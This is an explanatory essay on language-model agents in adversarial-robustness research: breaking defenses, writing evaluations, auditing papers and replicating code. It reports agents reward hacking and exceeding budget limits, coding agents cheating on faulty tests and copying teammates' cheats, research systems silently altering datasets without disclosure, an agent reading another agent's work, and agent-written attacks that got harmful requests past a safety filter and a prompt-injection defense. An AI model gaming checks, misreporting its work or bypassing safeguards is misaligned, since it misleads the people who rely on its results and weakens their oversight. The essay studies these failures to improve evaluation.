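Carlini and colleagues reported better scores when they presented the benchmark at ICML in July 2025. The table includes these scores and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from March.

| Attacker | Textbook-style defenses broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

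Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did about equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defenses, so a test on tidy code would not have shown most of the difference. The gap between the two columns also suggests that in 2025 the agents had more trouble with messy research code than with the attacks.

Even a perfect attacker would probably not score 100% on the real defenses. Several of them are forms of adversarial training, which nobody has broken to this extent. TRADES, for example, had 85.4% accuracy on unaltered images, and the best attack in the March study reduced that to 57.2%. The agents may have done nearly everything possible against TRADES and still been marked as failing.

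The results on Sabre are more informative, because Carlini had already broken every version. Of the three versions in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced one from 99.8% accuracy to 3.1% and another from 87.9% to 18.6%. Against the third, the best attack by any agent left accuracy at 99.2%. A reader who saw only that result might have wrongly concluded that the defense was highly robust.

Nobody appears to have published scores for newer models. The public record of the attacks, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, ends with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models have since become much better at long programming tasks, so the 37% score from mid-2025 is probably lower than what agents could achieve now.

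### Why a break counts for more than a failure

When an agent breaks an image classifier, anyone can verify the attack by running a short separate script on the altered images, as they would for a human attacker. This check does not require trusting the agent, and it works even if the agent misunderstood the defense or its code had many other errors. The agent should not have access to the script, however, because it could edit the script to produce a false success.

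Even a confirmed break in AutoAdvExBench applies only to the version of the defense tested. Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have simplified some defenses or chosen poor settings for them, so a critic would have to repeat the attack on the original developers' model before rejecting the developers' claim.

An agent's failure to break a defense is harder to interpret than a success, because it can come from the defense, the attack or an old software library. Suppose half of all new defenses are weak, and an agent breaks 37% of the weak ones and none of the sound ones. If the agent fails against a new defense, the chance that the defense is weak falls only from 50% to 39%. A failure by an agent that broke 95% of weak defenses would lower it to 5%. Failures will therefore be better evidence that a defense is sound as agents improve, but only if somebody keeps measuring how often agents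 break defenses known to be weak.

The agent's log can also help readers interpret a failed attack. If the agent never got the model to run, its failure is no evidence of robustness. The failure is some evidence if the agent obtained a useful gradient and found planted adversarial examples but still could not break the real model.

Successful and failed attacks can both be harder to interpret when the target is a language model. If a judge decides whether a jailbreak worked, an agent that tries thousands of attacks will tend to find some that the judge wrongly counts as successful, along with some that really work. Nasr and colleagues note that human experts still routinely break language model defenses that automated attacks could not, so a failed automated attack may not mean that a defense is robust.

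### Published breaks and the cost of an attack

Other researchers had already broken some of the defenses in AutoAdvExBench, and their papers or code may be in a language model's training data. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues did not consider this a major problem, since the agents' success rates were low and giving an agent the published attack on a defense did not noticeably help. That argument may no longer hold, because a more capable model could make better use of the papers and code it was trained on.

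An altered image that fools the model refutes the claim even if the agent copied the method from a published paper. Prior knowledge does matter when somebody uses the benchmark to predict how an agent would do against a new defense, which has no published break to copy. The best remedy is to test agents on defenses that appeared after their training ended, and Carlini and colleagues suggest updating the benchmark this way.

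Cost is a smaller obstacle. In the March study, language model fees ranged from $0.51 per defense for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $3.74 for o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI. At the higher price, a conference could try an agent on 100 defenses for $374. An expert working at the pace of Carlini's recorded attack would need about 250 hours for the same number. The fees exclude the computer with a graphics card that ran the attacks, and newer models may use far more text per attempt. The conference would also need working code and trained weights for every defense, which authors often do not supply.

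### Agents that design new attacks

In AutoAdvExBench, the agents mostly had to apply known attacks to unfamiliar code. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents can also improve the attacks. It gave agents more than 30 published methods for attacking language models and a program that scored each new method under a fixed computing budget. The agents wrote a method, read its score and tried again, without human help in most cases. The best of their methods outperformed all the published ones, including on a model and a task that the agents had not worked on.

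The agents made most of their progress by combining parts of existing methods and tuning their settings. They rarely came up with new ideas, and agents that started with only one published method did much worse. The agents are still useful as checkers, because human attackers have also broken many defenses with known techniques. Their progress also shows that the published attacks could have been stronger, so a defense that survived those attacks had passed an easier test than its developers may have thought.

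Some agents raised their scores without improving the attack. One began exceeding the task's fixed limits and searching for lucky random starting points. Tests on examples the agents had not seen exposed this problem. Another agent found a shortcut that worked only because of how the researchers had set up the exercise, and they excluded it from their main comparison. Anyone who uses agents to check a defense needs similar safeguards, because an agent's attack could exceed its budget, as the first attack on the self-ensemble did.

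*Claudini* proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum test for any new defense, and argues that a robustness claim is not credible if the defense cannot survive it. This is a reasonable minimum because an agent can adapt its attack to each defense, which a fixed package such as AutoAttack cannot do, and developers can run the agent before they submit a paper.

A developer who wants a good result could choose a weak agent, stop it early or give it confusing code. A paper that reports that a defense survived an agent's search for attacks should therefore name the model, state the computing budget and publish the agent's logs. It should also report whether the same agent, with the same budget, could break a similar defense that is known to be weak.

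## What changes when language models write the research code?

A model that can write an attack for a critic can also write the defense, its evaluation and the paper reporting both. The most recent figures on how well agents do such work come from the companies that build them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the work coding agents do for the company's own researchers. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October the agents finished an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, which may explain part of the rise.

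In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. Writing an adaptive attack is probably more like that coding than like checking a training run.

Anthropic says its model Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself produced some of the ratings behind the figure. Outsiders can only partly check such numbers. The evaluation organisation METR had extensive access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had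 found most informative.

None of these figures measures the share of published research code that models wrote, or how many errors that code contains. Direct evidence on robustness code comes mainly from AutoAdvExBench and *Claudini*, where agents wrote attacks. The studies of agents that develop a method, evaluate it and write the paper come from other areas of machine learning, so applying their results to defenses is an inference.

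### Bugs that improve the result

A bug in an attack makes the defense look better, so the developer has less reason to look for it than for most machine learning bugs, which lower a model's score. Suppose an agent writes a PGD evaluation in which the image passes through a function that has no gradient. The program stops with an error, and the agent removes the error by supplying a gradient of zero. The program now runs, but PGD never moves any image from its starting point, and the results table shows 85% accuracy under attack.

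One agent in AutoAdvExBench made a similar repair when it substituted the sum of the pixel values for a component without a gradient. The mistake only spoiled a critic's attack, but in a developer's evaluation it could have led to a false robustness claim. People make such mistakes too, as in the wrapper in Sabre's code. Nobody appears to have measured whether models make them more or less often than people do.

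Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for hidden errors in two systems that carry out research projects from idea to finished paper. They invented a classification task and secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a sound method should score no more than about 80% or 70%. In one of 20 runs, a system called Agent Laboratory used only part of the dataset and reported 71.0% where the limit was 70%. In another, it created its own data and wrote in its logs that this was to train faster. It disclosed neither change in its papers. The other system, The AI Scientist v2, also replaced or cut down the dataset in five runs and did not always disclose this in its papers.

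The experiment was designed to detect training on the test data, and neither system did this. The undisclosed changes would have been hard to notice from the papers, because a score one point above the limit looks unremarkable and real tasks have no known limit. Both systems used language models that are now well over a year old, so the rates may have changed.

Errors also spread when later work builds on earlier work. OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians can follow a proof line by line, but a table of robust accuracies shows only the attack's final result. If several agents reuse one faulty attack function, every table they produce with it will contain the same error.

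### When the paper and the code disagree

An agent can also write correct code and describe it wrongly. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 real discrepancies between 72 papers and their code, using complaints in code repositories and reports by people who had tried to reproduce the work. In one, the paper described scaling a network's signals by two learned numbers, but the code first squeezed both numbers into the range from 0 to 1. Slightly more than half were conflicts of this kind. In the rest, the paper left out an important step in the code or described a step that the code lacked.

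Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 language models each paper with its code and asked them to list the discrepancies. The best models found 43 of the 92 real discrepancies (46.7%). The models had particular trouble finding steps that the paper left out, such as the rounding in Sabre. A model that searches the code for each of the paper's claims can miss a step the paper never mentions.

Searching in both directions finds more discrepancies but also raises more false alarms. In a test on the same collection, *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that a single GPT-5.4 agent caught 58.7% of the discrepancies, and that a simple team of agents, some starting from the paper and others from the code, caught 75%. The precision figures imply about 5 false alarms for the single agent and 24 for the team. Many of these came from agents that read too much into a general description or reported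 trivial details of the code. Dude adds rounds of negotiation between the agents to filter them out.

These studies measure how well models detect discrepancies, not how often model-written papers contain them. *SciCoQA* also excludes ordinary bugs, since they can exist regardless of what the paper says. It would count a discrepancy if the paper reports 100 steps of PGD and the code runs ten, but not if a gradient error makes all 100 steps useless. A tool could therefore score perfectly on this benchmark and still miss the typical failure of a robustness evaluation.

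### Twenty variants and one winner

Agents make it cheap to try many versions of a defense and publish the best one. Suppose an agent writes 20 variants, each with its own evaluation code, and each has an independent 5% chance of a bug that weakens the attack. The chance that at least one has such a bug is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If the variants' true robust accuracy is between 40% and 45%, and the bug adds 15 points, any buggy variant will score higher than every sound one. A developer who picks the highest score then publishes an inflated result 64% of the time, although only 5% of variants are buggy. The table also shows the effect of automatic tests that catch four out of five bugs, which lowers the share of buggy variants to 1%.

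| Variants tried | Chance that the winner is buggy, without tests | With tests that catch four bugs in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

All of these numbers are assumptions, and the result depends on them. A variant whose bug adds only half a point would often score lower than a sound variant. If all 20 variants share one evaluation program, the chance of a bug in that program stays at 5%, though a bug would then affect every score. Even if the shared program has no bugs, a variant can contain a component that masks gradients, and choosing the highest score still favors the variant that defeats this particular attack. Testing the winner with an attack that wasn't used to choose it would help with both bugs and masked gradients.

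Researchers chose among variants before they had agents, but there is evidence that automated systems also choose badly. Luo and colleagues gave each of the two systems they tested five candidate projects, ranked in the same order by training, validation and test scores. They then reversed only the test scores. Both systems systematically favored candidates with high test scores, even when the other scores were poor. The choice of dataset can introduce bias even earlier. When The AI Scientist v2 was given the best published score for each dataset, 47.1% of its selections came from the easiest group, compared with 18.0% when it was not.

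A search over many versions does not always inflate the result. *Claudini* compared its agents with a conventional program that tunes an attack's settings. For one published attack, tuning lowered the average loss by 2.08 on the examples used for tuning but by only 1.57 on new ones (a lower loss means a stronger attack), so about a quarter of the apparent gain disappeared. The agents' best method improved on the same attack by 3.66 on the tuning examples and 3.76 on new ones, so its gain did not shrink. The losses varied a lot between examples, but the comparison shows why a developer should keep some examples out of the search.

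### Passing the check without doing the work

An agent can also raise its score on purpose by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Researchers call this reward hacking. The agent in *Claudini* began exceeding the task's fixed limits only after about 95 versions, when it had run out of legitimate improvements.

That agent was supposed to make an attack stronger. An agent developing a defense can cheat more easily, because anything that weakens the attack raises its score. It could run the attack for fewer steps, leave part of the defense out of the gradient, or stop after the first failure. There seems to be no published estimate of how often agents cheat this way.

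In the largest experiment on cheating by coding agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave 20,111 agents ordinary programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated.

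When single agents were told, in one added sentence, that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents without that sentence. Developers give a similar instruction when they tell an agent to keep any variant that improves the robustness score.

Cheating also spread between agents. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer that read the code approved one of 172 cheats. The record marked nearly all of these cheats as rejected, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them there still went on to cheat. A reviewer that rejects a bad submission should therefore also remove it from the files that other agents read.

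The results varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so developers cannot assume that one company's models are always safer. No honest solution could pass in the experiments, and most of the experiments planted the first cheat, so the rates are not estimates of how often agents cheat in normal research.

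Warnings greatly reduced cheating in some settings. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 after two. But most agents still cheated after a warning if the record already showed the cheat as accepted. A robustness project would be safer if the agent could not edit the attack code and somebody ran the final evaluation outside the agent's control.

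### More papers for the same reviewers

Cheaper code and writing also mean more submissions, and reviewers already have little time for each. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming Caused by Fully Automated Scientific Agents* (Shan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of $15 for an entire paper produced by The AI Scientist, and $2.33 for one from another system. Some generated papers have passed review. Luo and colleagues mention papers, produced with varying amounts of human help, that were accepted at ICLR workshops and at the main conference of ACL, a language-processing society, in 2025.

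Shan and colleagues worry about deliberate flooding. If a conference keeps its acceptance rate fixed, somebody could submit thousands of worthless papers to improve the odds of a few real ones. For a fixed rate α, with H human papers and A generated papers that reviewers all reject, the acceptance rate for the human papers is

α · (1 + A/H)

If the conference accepted 25% of submissions and received 20,000 human papers and 4,000 generated ones, it would accept 6,000 papers, all human, and the acceptance rate for human papers would rise to 30%. At $15 each, the generated papers would cost $60,000. Reviewers would have 20% more work, and the conference would accept 1,000 papers that it would otherwise have rejected.

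Shan and colleagues tested the method with one generated paper, which they submitted automatically and promptly removed. They do not report that anyone has flooded a conference this way. Organisers could also defeat the scheme by lowering the acceptance rate instead of holding it constant. Robustness research seems likelier to be affected by honest authors who use agents to finish more papers.

### What cheaper code makes possible

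The same tools also reduce the work of checking. Rebuilding a defense from its paper used to take far longer than attacking it, which is one reason replications are rare. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite Paper2Code, a system that writes the code from the paper alone, with a replication rate of roughly 45% on a public benchmark. Raff's rate by hand was 63.5% in his 2019 study. The two figures come from different papers and use different criteria, so they do not show how far the system lags behind manual replication. Even a lower success rate can be useful, though, when each attempt takes little human time.

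Baumgärtner and Gurevych warn that generated code may run and perform well while implementing a different method from the one in the paper. Breaking such a program would not show that the published defense fails. A critic should therefore first check that the rebuilt model matches the published accuracy on unaltered images, and then repeat any successful attack on the original model if it is available.

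Agents can also keep old code running. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes projects in which coding agents modernised research software. In one, GPT-5.5 replaced the outdated installation process of a library for reading genetic data. In another, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex ported about 10,000 lines of an immunology program from TensorFlow to PyTorch, a newer machine learning library, taking turns as developer and reviewer. Similar ports would let critics attack old defenses, such as the TensorFlow ones in AutoAdvExBench that no agent could break in March 2025.

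A defense ported to another library needs a stricter test than most research software. Two versions can give every image the same label and still have different gradients, for example because one uses its library's zero gradient for a rounding step and the other uses a replacement gradient supplied by a developer. Whoever requests the port should therefore compare gradients as well as labels, using the same images and random numbers.

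Automatic tests could help even more, because most of the warning signs in earlier evaluations are easy to check for in code. An agent could write tests that a developer can easily run on every variant. In the illustration above, though, a developer who adds these tests but also goes from 20 variants to 100 gains almost nothing, so the benefit depends on not trying many more variants at the same time.

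Agents can also write a new attack for each defense. In *Claudini*, the best published attack got 48% of 40 new harmful requests past a safety filter, and the best agent-written attack got 80% past it. Against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 82% to 100%.

Automated research also leaves a more complete record than most human research. Luo and colleagues built a language-model auditor to judge whether research by automated systems contained particular flaws. Its accuracy was 51%, about chance, when it was given only the finished paper, and 74% when it was also given the logs and code. They recommend that conferences require logs and code for automated research. If a log listed every variant, readers could also see how many the developer had tried, which they need to know to judge the selection effect.

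### When the same model writes the defense and the audit

An audit adds little if the auditor makes the same mistakes as the author. Suppose 50 evaluations contain a bug that weakens the attack, and the auditor misses one bug in five, whatever its cause. It leaves 10 undetected. Now suppose that 30 of the 50 bugs come from a misunderstanding the auditor shares with the author, such as a belief that BPDA is always the strongest choice. If the auditor misses all 30, and one in five of the others, it leaves 34 undetected. Testing the auditor on bugs from other authors would not reveal the difference.

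These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody appears to have measured how much a model's errors in writing robustness code overlap with its errors in checking it. There is some evidence that different models produce similar ideas. In *Claudini*, the two best agents used models from different companies, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, and independently arrived at the same idea for an attack. Using another company's model as the auditor should still help, but it does not guarantee different errors. The neural network verifiers that gave the same false proofs also had separate developers, and shared only a library.

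Agents can also lose their independence during a project. A Codex agent in the same study noticed that a Claude agent was using the same graphics cards, read the other agent's current solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point. An auditor with access to the author's files could reuse the author's attack and present the matching result as independent confirmation.

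Starting a fresh session for the audit seems to help. Among Vaid's agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%. This experiment concerned deliberate cheating, and a fresh session would not correct a mistaken belief that comes from the model's training.

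If a language model writes an attack that breaks its own defense, a short script can confirm the result, so the attack doesn't need to come from an independent source. If the attack fails, the same error may have produced both the defense and the attack. Before counting the failed attack as evidence for the defense, a developer should have another model or a person write a new one using only the threat model.

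### Does an agent's rewrite count as replication?

López-Moreno and colleagues would not count a check if the agent has seen the original authors' code, but they admit that independence is hard to judge when that code is public. Checkers would therefore have to disclose any access to the code and state that they worked independently, and the publisher would treat a false statement as misconduct.

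That statement is harder to make when an agent writes the code. The agent's training data may include the authors' repository, and the person running the agent usually cannot find out whether it does. An agent told to work from a paper could also find the authors' code online. In *Claudini*, an agent given only one published attack to start from found another on the internet and used it.

The person running the agent can block internet access, keep the original code out of the agent's files and publish a log of what it opened, which is more reliable than a human checker's memory. The model may still have seen the original code in training. This is least likely for papers that appeared after its training ended, so agents are better suited to replicating new defenses than famous old ones.

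An agent that translated Sabre's released code line by line would probably have copied the faulty BPDA wrapper and obtained the same inflated accuracy. An agent that worked only from the paper would have left out the rounding step, and so might have exposed the difference between the defense described in the paper and the one Diallo and Patras later defended.
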